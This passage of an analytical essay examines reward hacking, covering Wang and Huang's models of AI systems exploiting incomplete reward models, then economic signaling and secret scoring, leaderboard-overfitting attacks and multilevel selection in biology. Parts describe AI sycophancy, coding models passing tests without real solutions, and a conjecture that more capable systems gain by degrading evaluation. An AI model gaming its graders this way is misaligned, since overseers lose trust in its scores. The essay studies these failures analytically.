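Suppose developers value two qualities with a weight of 1 each, but the reward covers only one of them, also with a weight of 1. If the reward accounts for 80% of the system's motivation and the developers' aims for 20%, the effective weights are 1.0 for the measured quality and 0.2 for the other. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it and total effort is 1, the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, about 0.96 to 0.04. The total value is 1.18,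 compared with 1.41 for an equal split.

For many reward models, developers can calculate how strongly each quality raises the score, and so estimate the index before they release a system. Wang and Huang give the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If the people who rated the training examples could not reliably tell a pleasant wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, the reward model probably overweights pleasing the user, and the index predicts too much effort on doing so. Wang and Huang leave testing such predictions to future work.

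When total effort is fixed, the index of a measured quality has to be compared with those of the other qualities, not with 1. Wang and Huang take a value below 1 to mean that the measured quality gets too little effort, but this does not follow. If the reward weight in the example falls from 1 to 0.9, the measured quality has an index of 0.92 yet still attracts about 95% of the effort.

Wang and Huang's most striking claim is that as developers add tools, the share of qualities they can test falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. They think such spending is unsustainable. Suppose every pair of tools interacts, and developers can afford to test ten qualities per tool. Ten tools create 55 qualities, and the developers can test them all. A hundred tools create 5,050, of which they can test a fifth, and a thousand create about 500,000, of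 which they can test 2%. But the calculation assumes that a constant share of tool pairs interact, and that share could well fall as developers add more.

Lower coverage also does not necessarily mean more harm. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound, but they prove only that some distortion always exists, not that it grows as coverage falls. In a version of the worked example with many equally valuable qualities and the same two effective weights, the system loses 17% of the attainable value when the score covers half of the qualities, 25% when it covers a sixth, and 7% when it covers one in a hundred. The loss is small at 1% coverage because a few measured qualities can absorb only so much effort before returns diminish, and the system spreads the rest evenly. If the system responded only to the score, it would lose 90% at that coverage. The danger from low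 coverage therefore depends heavily on how far the system has adopted the developers' aims.

The result also depends on the qualities competing for effort. Suppose a fifth of the effort spent on the measured quality also counts towards the unmeasured one. The system then puts all its effort into the measured quality, but still reaches a total value of 1.45 out of a possible 1.50. If half of the effort carries over, putting all of it into the measured quality is the best choice, so nothing is lost. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap weakens the distortion, but the second case is a counterexample to their claim that some distortion persists as long as the overlap is imperfect.

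A single score can depend on every quality of the work, which weakens the axiom that an evaluation must miss something. Wang and Huang argue that even one overall score gives only one dimension of feedback and leaves the others uncontrolled. But if the score in the example were the sum of the two qualities, a system that maximised it would split its effort equally and lose nothing. This depends on whether the score and the true objective improve fastest in the same direction, as in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. For complex work they probably won't, but that has to be shown for each score.

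### Signals that cost more to fake

A worker can also score well without doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Measuring more subjects would not have stopped her if she could get those answers too. A better defence is a measure so hard to fake that the reward is not worth the effort.

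Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the standard model. Some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive in the model, but an amount *y* of it costs productive workers *y*/2 and the others *y*. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises either kind of worker's wage by 1. Productive workers gain by meeting a requirement below 2, and the others lose by meeting one above 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates them. In general, a signal separates honest senders from fakers when its benefit is greater than the honest sender's cost and less than the faker's.

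Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation for animal displays in *Mate Selection* (1975). On this view, a peahen can trust a peacock's tail because it is a handicap that only a male in good condition can bear. Alan Grafen modeled the idea mathematically in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). In his model, signals stay honest if a given increase in display reduces a weak male's chance of survival more than a strong male's.

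Later critics objected to the assumption that honest signals must be wasteful. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language* (2001), argued that an honest signal can cost little as long as a false one would cost a lot. Spence's condition allows for this, since it sets no lower limit on the honest sender's cost. A money-back guarantee, for example, costs a maker of reliable goods very little and a maker of bad goods a lot. Audits work the same way. If faking gains a candidate 1, an audit that catches 5% of fakers and fines each of them 30 gives faking an expected cost of 1.5, while honest candidates pay nothing. A good reputation may also be easy for an honest person to keep and hard for a dishonest one to imitate for years.

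Some signals are physically tied to the quality they show. John Maynard Smith and David Harper call these indices in *Animal Signals* (2003). A tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach leaves a mark that shows its size, because a smaller tiger cannot reach as high, however hard it tries. Animals can still exaggerate some of these signals. A large red deer stag usually has a long vocal tract, which gives its roar lower resonances. Fitch and Reby found, in *The Descended Larynx Is Not Uniquely Human* (2001), that stags pull the larynx down while roaring, which lengthens the tract and makes them sound bigger. They can pull it only as far as the breastbone, so a roar at full stretch still indicates size.

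A program's output on a particular input is a kind of index, since it shows what the program does on that input, provided the program cannot alter the test. The output does not show what the program would do on any other input, so a program that stores the answers can pass.

A costly signal can fail when candidates get better at faking. Suppose that meeting Spence's requirement costs a faker the requirement divided by the faker's skill, *a*. A requirement of 1.5 keeps fakers out until their skill reaches 1.5. Employers can then raise it to 1.9, but this increases honest workers' cost from 0.75 to 0.95, nearly everything they gain. Once fakers' skill reaches 2, faking costs no more than honest work, and no requirement can separate the two. However, if honest work becomes cheaper at the same rate as faking, employers can keep raising the requirement indefinitely. A more capable coding model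 is better at both fooling tests and writing correct programs, so greater ability weakens this defence only where it helps more with faking than with the task. This may happen on very hard problems, where Gui found most of the attempts to obtain an answer instead of deriving it.

Wang and Huang conjecture that there is a threshold of this kind. Below it, a system puts all its effort into its work, but above it, further work brings diminishing returns and the system gains more by making its output harder to evaluate. Past the threshold, a more able system could leave the developers worse off. They offer only a partial argument, which assumes that the payoff from degrading the evaluation grows with ability and that the evaluators' ability stays fixed, although developers can also use better AI systems to evaluate.

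Differences in gaming skill make a signal less informative even if everyone's skill is modest. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes a model by Frankel and Kartik in which a signal, such as a high position in search results, reflects both a website's relevance to the query and its skill at gaming the ranking. The search engine cannot separate the two. If relevance and gaming skill vary independently and contribute equally to the score, a high score is only half as informative as it looks, just as when half of the variation is luck.

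### Hiding the scoring rule

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examiners would test. In 2004 Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals, which had been gaming published lists of indicators. Ederer and colleagues asked when the benefits of such secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

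In Ederer and colleagues' model, an agent performs two tasks and finds one easier, but the principal doesn't know which. The principal wants balanced effort and pays according to a weighted sum of the two results. If she announces equal weights, the agent does only the easier task. She could pay extra for the harder task if she knew which it was. Offering a choice of contracts does not help, because a contract that pays one kind of agent enough extra for its harder task is even more attractive to the other kind, which finds that task easier. They prove that no menu of announced contracts of this type gets both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

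One proposal is to decide by coin toss which task will count for more, and to hide the outcome from the agent until it has chosen its effort. An agent that dislikes risk enough hedges by working on both tasks. Suppose the harder task costs 20% more per unit of effort and only the chosen task earns anything, at a rate of 1. With a risk aversion of 4, the agent puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With a risk aversion of 1, the split is 0.31 to 0.12. Below a risk aversion of about 0.4, the agent ignores the harder task, as it would if the principal announced equal weights.

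Secrecy has a price because the principal must compensate the agent for the extra risk. A suitable announced contract is better if any of these conditions holds:

- The principal knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent has too little aversion to risk to hedge.
- The principal's desire for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for the easier task.

Secret scoring works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, when it is very averse to risk and the results contain little noise, or when the noise affects both results almost identically. As these conditions approach their limits, the principal does nearly as well as if she knew the agent's preference. If she values balance between the tasks enough, she also does better than with any announced contract.

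This argument depends on risk aversion, which limits how far it applies to machine learning. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which makes the learner neutral to risk. Choosing between two weighted sums by coin toss therefore gives the learner the same incentive as announcing their average.

Keeping exam topics secret can also motivate a candidate who does not mind risk. If examiners can test only ten topics out of a hundred and announce which, candidates have no reason to study the other ninety. If they keep the choice secret, each topic has a one-in-ten chance of appearing. When knowing a tested topic is worth 1, studying any given topic has an expected value of 0.1. Studying all hundred is therefore worthwhile if each takes effort equivalent to 0.05. If each takes 0.2, no topic is worth studying, and announcing the ten would have produced more learning. Ederer and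 colleagues note that Edward Lazear found conditions in which secrecy improves incentives in a model where examiners can test only some topics.

Secrecy can also harm the party that keeps the secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank whose loan rule is designed to withstand gaming. The bank expects applicants to improve their figures, for example by taking out more credit cards, so it sets a higher approval threshold. The rule works well if applicants know the threshold, but if the bank keeps it secret, they have to estimate it from the results of people they know.

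Suppose applicants with a true score of 0 or more are creditworthy, and anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points. The bank sets the bar at 2, which exactly the creditworthy applicants can reach. If applicants believe the bar is at 1.9, everyone with a true score between 0 and 1.9 raises their score to 1.9, and the bank rejects them, along with the few between 1.9 and 2 who see no need to raise theirs. If true scores follow a standard normal distribution, this error of 0.1 points leads the bank to reject nearly half of all applicants even though they are creditworthy. Overestimating the bar by the same amount does much less damage, because only the creditworthy applicants with true scores between 0 and 0.1, about 4% of all applicants, give up.

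Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the bank's error rate the price of opacity. In a simulation of this example, it was about 0.5 when applicants saw very few past decisions, and it levelled off at about 0.3 even when their estimates of the rule were almost perfect. Secrecy changes the outcome only for applicants whom the bank would have approved under an open rule and now turns down. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price is positive if this group's share of all applicants is more than twice the bank's error rate under an open rule. Turning these applicants down corrects a mistake only if approving them would have been one, so most of the changes must then be new mistakes.

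Ghalme and colleagues found the same thing when they used 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper to simulate how applicants would change six features of their applications. Secrecy reduced the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points even when they had 4,096. Secrecy was worst for applicants with few contacts, who had less information.

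These results concern a bank that hides its rule but assumes that applicants know it. The price of opacity can be negative. Ghalme and colleagues also show that a bank able to predict applicants' guesses about the rule could learn a rule suited to those guesses. Secrecy does harm here because even good candidates must adjust to the rule to pass. It does not cause this harm where honest work passes without knowledge of the rule.

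### What repeated scores reveal

A rule is hard to keep secret if candidates can see its results. The OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to reconstruct Germany's secret credit-scoring formula. The same problem is easier to analyse in machine-learning competitions. The organisers publish test items without the answers, contestants submit predicted answers, and a leaderboard shows how many each contestant got right.

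*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far leaderboard scores can be from true performance. If contestants fix all *k* submissions before seeing any scores, the largest error on *n* test items is of order √((log *k*)/*n*). If they use earlier scores to design later submissions, it can be of order √(*k*/*n*). For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, that is about 0.03 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, ignoring constant factors.

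The attack that produces the larger error is simple. A contestant submits lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least half, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists on each item. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 10,000 items and 1,000 lists, the vote would score about 57%, compared with about 51.6% for the best single list, but it would still be only 50% accurate on new items. The contestant can do this without looking at the questions, just as Ofria's digital organisms got past his test without access to its code.

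An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items with random labels, so no predictor's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Each item had 10,000 random attributes. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and combined them into a predictor. The predictor scored over 63% on the test set, which the analyst had already used to choose the attributes.

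Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, relate the size of the error to the information that passes from the test set into the final choice. For the share of right answers on *n* independent items, their bound becomes:

average overstatement ≤ 0.59 × √(bits/*n*)

The number of bits measures how much the choice depends on chance features of the test set, which would change if a new set were drawn in the same way. If the choice doesn't depend on the scores, both the number of bits and the average overstatement are zero. On a test of 10,000 items, picking the best of 1,000 fixed submissions uses at most 10 bits, which limits the average overstatement to 0.02. Overstating accuracy by an average of 0.3 takes at least 2,600 bits. A thousand exact scores can carry that much, but a thousand pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, which limits the average overstatement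 to 0.19.

Organisers can therefore protect a hidden test by releasing less about it. Blum and Hardt's Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. A score can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the test. The error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which is about 0.12 in the example and 0.13 after a million submissions. The protection weakens if a contestant opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

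Dwork and colleagues use a related method called Thresholdout, which compares an analyst's result on the training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it releases the hidden-data result with random noise added. The analyst can then check a very large number of results against the same hidden data, as long as they do not fail the comparison too often.

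Overfitting in real competitions has been much less than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on predicting photo quality. The differences between the public scores and scores on separate hidden data were within the range expected from chance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) cites replications of a heavily reused test of 50,000 items, in which the best models also did well on newly collected items.

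Part of the explanation is that many tests have more than two possible answers, which makes random guessing less informative. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) gives attacks that reach the largest possible overfitting, which for *m* possible answers is roughly the larger of √(*k*/(*mn*)) and *k*/*n*. With ten possible answers, the example's 0.3 falls to about 0.1. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that similar submissions reveal less, because a new one's score is mostly known from the others. Blum and Hardt observe that contestants who only check whether they have beaten their previous best are effectively following the Ladder's rule.

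Reinforcement learning is probably closer to the attack than to an ordinary competition, since every score influences the next attempts. Hidden tests in model training may therefore leak faster than a leaderboard that people use casually. Developers can avoid leaks about particular items by drawing new ones for each attempt, but this does not help with a consistent flaw in the grader. If a reward model always gives longer answers higher scores, a system can learn from its scores to write longer answers, however often the developers replace the questions. This flaw is not an error in the sense of Russo and Zou's bound, because the score would be just as high on a new test set.

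## Evidence from biology on selection at several levels

A system can exploit a reward model that overrates long answers because the score is separate from the quality of the answer. In natural selection, by contrast, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves, and a gene's fitness is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. These numbers record reproduction that has already happened and aren't used to decide who reproduces, so a gene can raise its fitness only by leaving more copies.

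Animals deceive one another. A cuckoo's egg exploits the reed warbler's rule for which eggs to incubate, and a weak male can exploit a female's rule for choosing a mate if his display is easy to fake. The warbler and the female are graders and can be wrong, but the cuckoo still produces a real chick. Ofria's digital organisms likewise got past his isolated test, but they really did replicate outside it.

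Natural selection escapes gaming in this sense only because fitness does not stand in for any further objective, such as health or even the survival of the species. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups*, describe "Trojan genes", which raise an animal's reproductive success but make its offspring less likely to survive. Such a gene can spread until the population dies out.

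A breeder is in much the same position as a developer who trains a model. She wants a productive flock, and she chooses which birds reproduce using a proxy, such as the number of eggs each hen lays. A bird can game this proxy by scoring well without making the flock more productive.

In nature, selection at one level can conflict with selection at another. A gene can spread at the expense of the body that carries it, and an individual can prosper at the expense of its group. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines these elements as stretches of DNA that are passed on more often at a cost to the rest of the genome, whether or not the organism suffers. Biologists once considered them oddities, but *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) reports that they are widespread across the tree of life. For the body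 or the group, such conflict is the nearest thing in nature to gaming. Biology therefore has a lot of evidence on what happens when selection acts at more than one level, and on what keeps the lower level in check.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average of any trait. Its two-level form separates selection between groups from selection within them. *The Price Equation Program* (2018) writes it as:

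Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* × Δ*p*)

Here *p* is the share of one type, say cooperators, in a group, *w* is the group's fitness divided by the average for all groups, and Δ*p* is the change in that share. The first term is a covariance across groups, which is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015) uses this term as the formal definition of group selection. The second term is the average change within groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more.

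Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. Each member's fitness is 1 plus twice the share of cooperators in their group, minus 0.2 if the member cooperates.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Fitness of anyone else | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
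| Cooperators after | 192 of 244 (78.7%) | 24 of 136 (17.6%) | 216 of 380 (56.8%) |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall because group A grows much faster. Average fitness is 2.44 in group A and 1.36 in group B, or 1.28 and 0.72 when divided by the overall average of 1.9. Each group's relative fitness differs from the average by 0.284, and its share of cooperators differs from the average by 0.3, so the first term is 0.284 × 0.3, or 8.5 percentage points. The second term is −1.7 points, which brings the overall rise to 6.8 points.

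Cooperation spreads whenever the gain between groups is larger than the loss within them. If cooperators add *b* × *p* to everyone's fitness and each pays a cost *c*, as in this example, the condition reduces to

*b* × *r* > *c*, where *r* = *V*/(*p̄* × (1 − *p̄*))

and *V* is the variance of the share of cooperators between groups. The ratio *r* is 0 if all groups have the same mix and 1 if every group consists of a single type. In the example it is 0.36, so the left side is 0.72, well above the cost of 0.2. If the groups had 55% and 45% cooperators instead, *r* would be 0.01 and cooperators would decline. They break even when the shares are about 66% and 34%.

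If the two groups keep growing at these rates, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 70% after five generations and then falls, because by then nearly everyone belongs to group A, where cooperators lose ground in every generation. The gain lasts only if something keeps re-creating the differences between groups, for example by starting new groups from a few founders or by housing families together. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which cooperating destroys the cooperator. The two terms of the Price equation balanced at an average group size of about 1.5 individuals, and the trait could not persist in larger groups. When groups are that small, most contain only one type, so cheaters rarely share a group with cooperators they could exploit.

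Groups can also form without anyone setting them up. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (2022), colonies form as individuals compete for space. Selection among these colonies favours altruists, even though selection within each colony works against them.

### Selecting whole cages of hens

Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the animal breeder William Muir began an experiment to test whether selection could solve the problem. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that he housed each cock's daughters in a shared cage, with their beaks intact, and kept or rejected the family as a whole. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line in single-bird cages.

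| Selected line in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, selected hens housed in groups died no more often than unselected hens housed alone (9.1%). Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, which surprised Muir. More than half of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since a hen laying at the old rate would have produced about 181 eggs in 348 days. The hens also laid at a higher rate, and their eggs stayed the same weight.

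*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes what happened when a company selected the best individual layers. Muir's birds came from a commercial line called Dekalb, and the company went on selecting its own birds for productivity in single-bird cages. About 20 years after taking the first sample, the researchers took a second and compared the modern commercial hens with the group-selected hens and an unselected line from the original stock. In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs and the unselected hens the fewest. In cages of twelve, the group-selected hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in these cages had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 20% of the group-selected hens.

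Two decades of choosing the best layers had therefore made the birds worse at living together. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection method. The commercial line had been selected for many more years, and its breeders had little reason to worry about pecking because commercial farms trim beaks and dim the lights.

The experiment is better known in another version. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist and prominent defender of group selection, writes in ProSocial World's *truth and reconciliation for group selection* that Muir bred one line from the most productive hen in each cage and another from the most productive cages. In Wilson's account, the first method favoured the nastiest hens, which laid more by suppressing their neighbours, and within six generations it had produced "a nation of psychopaths". Muir and colleagues describe a different design, which changes the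 lesson. The company's hens lived alone and could gain nothing by pecking, so selection did not directly reward aggression. But the company's score left out each hen's effect on other hens, so genes that happened to increase both laying and pecking could spread.

### Why the best individuals can make a worse flock

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the theory behind these results. A bird's genes have a direct effect *D* on its own performance and a social effect *S* on each of its cage mates. In a cage of *n* birds, its total effect on the flock is *D* + (*n* − 1) × *S*. If cage mates are unrelated and the breeder picks the best performers, the flock's average changes in proportion to

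Var(*D*) + (*n* − 1) × Cov(*D*, *S*)

The covariance is negative if birds that do well tend to make their cagemates do worse. When it is negative enough, or the cage holds enough birds, the whole expression is negative and selecting the best birds makes the next generation worse.

Muir and colleagues tested the theory with Japanese quail, which also fight and eat one another. They selected for weight at 43 days, in cages of 16, and recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before then. The only difference between the groups was that some cages held half-siblings and others held birds from different families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

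Their estimates for the quail were 24.6 for the variance of *D*, 1.04 for the variance of *S* and −1.2 for the covariance. With 15 cage mates, the expression equals 24.6 − 18, or 6.6, which is why selection in the mixed cages achieved so little. If the social effects stayed the same, selection would have reduced weight in cages of 22 or more birds, but Ellen and colleagues think these effects usually weaken as groups grow.

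When cage mates are related, a bird's performance also reflects the social effects of genes that it shares with them. With relatedness *r*, the expression becomes

*r* × Var(total effect) + (1 − *r*) × (Var(*D*) + (*n* − 1) × Cov(*D*, *S*))

For these quail, the variance of the total effect is 222.6, nine times the direct variance, because each bird affects 15 others. For half-siblings, *r* is 0.25 and the expression comes to about 61, roughly nine times the figure for mixed cages. Muir and colleagues observed a tenfold difference.

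Selecting individuals does not always backfire. Ellen and colleagues calculated how many days of survival one generation of equally strict selection would add in two kinds of laying hen:

| Hens and method | Unrelated cage mates | Half-siblings | Full siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purebred, best individuals | 9.7 | 12.6 | 15.5 |
| Purebred, best groups | 9.6 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| Crossbred, best individuals | −8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
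| Crossbred, best groups | 10.5 | 17.5 | 24.1 |

In the purebred hens, those with good genes for survival did not tend to shorten other hens' lives, so the two methods worked equally well when cage mates were unrelated. In the crossbred hens, those with good genes for survival did tend to shorten other hens' lives, so selecting the best individuals from cages of unrelated hens would have shortened lives. Ellen and colleagues found no general pattern across species. For example, mink that often bite others are also bitten often, so selecting the least-bitten mink would also reduce biting.

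Group selection always moves these averages in the right direction because a cage's output reflects each bird's effects on both itself and its cagemates. A score for individuals can include the same information. In another quail experiment that Ellen and colleagues describe, Muir estimated each bird's direct and social effects separately and selected on the total. Weight improved and mortality fell slightly. When he selected on the direct effect alone, weight did not improve and mortality rose. Scoring groups therefore seems to help largely because it captures more of each bird's effects, without anyone having to trace harm to particular birds.

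Keeping or rejecting whole families leaves fewer families to breed from, which increases inbreeding and uses up genetic variation. Muir and colleagues call classic group selection unsustainable "for the very reason it works". They estimate that breeders could get nearly the best possible response by giving the group's performance 20% of the weight in selection.

Results under commercial conditions have also been more modest than Muir's. Ellen and colleagues describe a breeding company that housed each candidate alone and selected candidates by how long their relatives survived in family cages. The selected line outlived an unselected one by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. Selection was weak because the company had to mate the birds before it knew much about survival. Deaths from cannibalism also varied a lot with light, crowding and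 climate.

Michael Wade's experiments with flour beetles in the 1970s are a useful comparison because he formed his groups at random. In one treatment he bred from the groups with the largest populations, and in another from the groups with the smallest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, groups in the first treatment averaged 178 beetles and groups in the second averaged 20. When Wade selected individuals for larger population size instead, the next generation's population was smaller, according to Ellen and colleagues.

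### Fair meiosis and the genes that break it

A body is a group of genes, and selection between bodies works well only if those genes have few ways to gain by disadvantaging one another. Most animals carry two versions of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of them to each offspring. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both versions an equal chance. A version that cannot bias meiosis can leave more copies only if its carriers, or relatives that share it, leave more offspring. Fair meiosis therefore has roughly the same effect on genes as Muir's cages had on hens.

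Some genes do bias the draw, which biologists call meiotic drive. The segregation distorter of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, for example, disrupts the development of sperm that carry the rival version. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, work out when a gene of this kind can spread. In their model, a parent with one copy passes it to a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring, where *t* is 0 for a fair draw and 1 for a gene that always gets through. If the gene also costs its carrier a fraction *c* of its offspring, it spreads when

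*c* < *t* × (1 − *c*)

A gene that reaches 90% of offspring has a *t* of 0.8, so it can spread even if it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by up to 44%. Once every member of the population has two copies, no other version of the gene remains for it to displace, so its advantage disappears, but the reduction in offspring continues.

Biologists who assume that organisms act to maximise their own fitness keep making good predictions, even though genes like this should be ruinous. One example is the ratio of sons to daughters, which many known selfish genes distort. In 1971 Egbert Leigh proposed an explanation he called the parliament of genes. A selfish gene harms most of the other genes in the same body, so a mutation in one of them that suppresses the selfish gene will tend to spread. Because these other genes are far more numerous, such a mutation is likely to arise.

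Scott and West tested this idea with equations and simulations, concentrating on genes that gain by distorting a trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. A suppressor spreads if it harms the organism less than the distortion does. If suppression reduces the number of offspring by 1%, a distorter that reduces it by 0.5% persists but does little harm. A distorter that reduces it by 10% makes suppression worthwhile, loses its advantage as the suppressor spreads and eventually disappears. Unsuppressed distorters also tend to evolve towards stronger distortion, because stronger versions transmit themselves better, and this takes them past the point at which suppressors spread.

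Suppression probably takes few resources in many cases. In *Drosophila*, the gene *nmy* blocks the sex-ratio distorter *Dox* by destroying the RNA copies that *Dox* needs to take effect.

New distorters keep appearing, so at any time some may not yet have met a suppressor. Let θ be the share of the genome that would gain from a given distortion. In Scott and West's model, if suppressors arise at the same rate per gene as distorters, the average distortion over time is about

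*k* × θ/(1 − θ)

where *k* is the distortion from a single unsuppressed gene. They estimate θ at about 0.001 for the *Drosophila* Y chromosome, which would gain from an excess of sons. For the genes in human females that would gain from an excess of daughters, the figure is about 0.04. The average distortion would then be 0.1% of *k* in the first case and 4% in the second. The size of the genome and the overall mutation rate make no difference, because they speed up both sides equally. Distortion grows with θ, however, and once a large share of the genome gains, several distorters are often present at the same time. The average can then be above the formula's value if each distorter needs its own special suppressor, or below it if suppressors also work on distorters they did not evolve to stop.

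This defence needs no foresight, but it works only if the cheat harms a large majority that can stop it at little loss to itself. It also starts only after a cheat has appeared, which fits the finding that selfish elements are common.

Some cheats do too little harm for selection between bodies to remove them. The essay *Fruit of Preterition* connects this to chance in reproduction. In a population of *N* individuals, selection can reliably act on a difference in fitness only if it is larger than about 1/*N*. Among 10,000 animals, selection between bodies has almost no effect on a gene that reduces its carrier's number of offspring by less than 0.01%. Such a gene can persist indefinitely if it also gains an advantage over other genes that is large enough for selection to act on.

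### Cancer and the body's controls

Selection among cells can also harm the body. A human body contains about 30 trillion cells, and every division can introduce a mutation that makes a cell divide faster than its neighbours. Selection among cells favours such mutations, and a tumour forms when several of them accumulate in one lineage.

The body limits selection among its own cells partly by starting from a single fertilised egg. All its cells begin with the same genes, so a skin cell that leaves no descendants outside the body still helps pass on copies of its genes through the eggs or sperm. In terms of the Price equation, there is almost no variation within the group for selection to act on. Mutation gradually restores some variation, but the body has further controls. Enzymes repair errors in copied DNA, and most cells divide only when they receive signals from other cells. The protein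 p53 can stop a damaged cell from dividing or cause it to kill itself. In most cells, the protective ends of the chromosomes shorten with each division, which limits how many times a lineage can divide. Immune cells also destroy some abnormal cells. A cancer usually has to get past several of these controls, which is one reason it tends to take decades to develop.

Nearly every cancer also dies with its host, so whatever a tumour has evolved to get past the controls is lost, and a tumour in another body has to start again. Bodies, however, inherit their defences, so selection can improve them over many generations. A few cancers do outlive their hosts. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial cancer when they bite one another, and dogs carry a sexually transmitted tumour that has survived for thousands of years by moving from host to host.

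A comparison that the epidemiologist Richard Peto made in the 1970s shows how much the controls matter. People have about a thousand times as many cells as mice and live much longer, so they should get far more cancer if every cell carried the same risk, but they do not. Elephants are larger still and have about 20 copies of the gene for p53, while people have one.

Even so, about one person in five develops cancer. Most cases occur late in life, when few people are still having children and natural selection does little to improve defences against cancer. Selection between bodies maintains these defences only as far as they affect reproduction.

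### The dispute over group selection

In the early 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals hold back from breeding so that their group does not run out of food. John Maynard Smith and George Williams replied that an animal that did not hold back would leave more offspring, and its descendants would soon take over the group. Most biologists came to agree. For group selection to outweigh selection between individuals, groups would need to be small, consist of close relatives, exchange few migrants and often die out. According to Muir and colleagues, these conditions seem so rare that most consider group selection an improbable way for cooperation to evolve.

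The main alternative was kin selection, which William Hamilton had proposed in 1964. A gene for helping can spread if relatives who receive the help are likely to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule is that helping evolves when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is their relatedness.

This is the condition from the example with two groups. The ratio *r* there measured how much the groups differed. It also measures how much more likely members of a group are to share a type than two individuals picked at random from the population (counting each cooperator as a member of its own group). Groups differ more from one another when their members are more alike. A biologist can say that cooperators spread because their group did better or because their help went mostly to other cooperators, and both calculations give a rise of 6.8 points.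 *Price's equation made clear* (2020) concludes that the two theories are different ways of thinking about the same process and that the long debate was "largely over nothing".

Wilson does not accept that kinship explains the hen results. ProSocial World argues that the cages held siblings under both methods, so relatedness cannot account for the difference between them. That argument depends on his version of the design, since the commercial hens in Muir's comparison came from selection in single cages. The quail experiment is better evidence, and relatedness alone made a tenfold difference in it. Wilson says that grouping siblings works by increasing variation between groups, so he and his critics hardly disagree about the mechanism.

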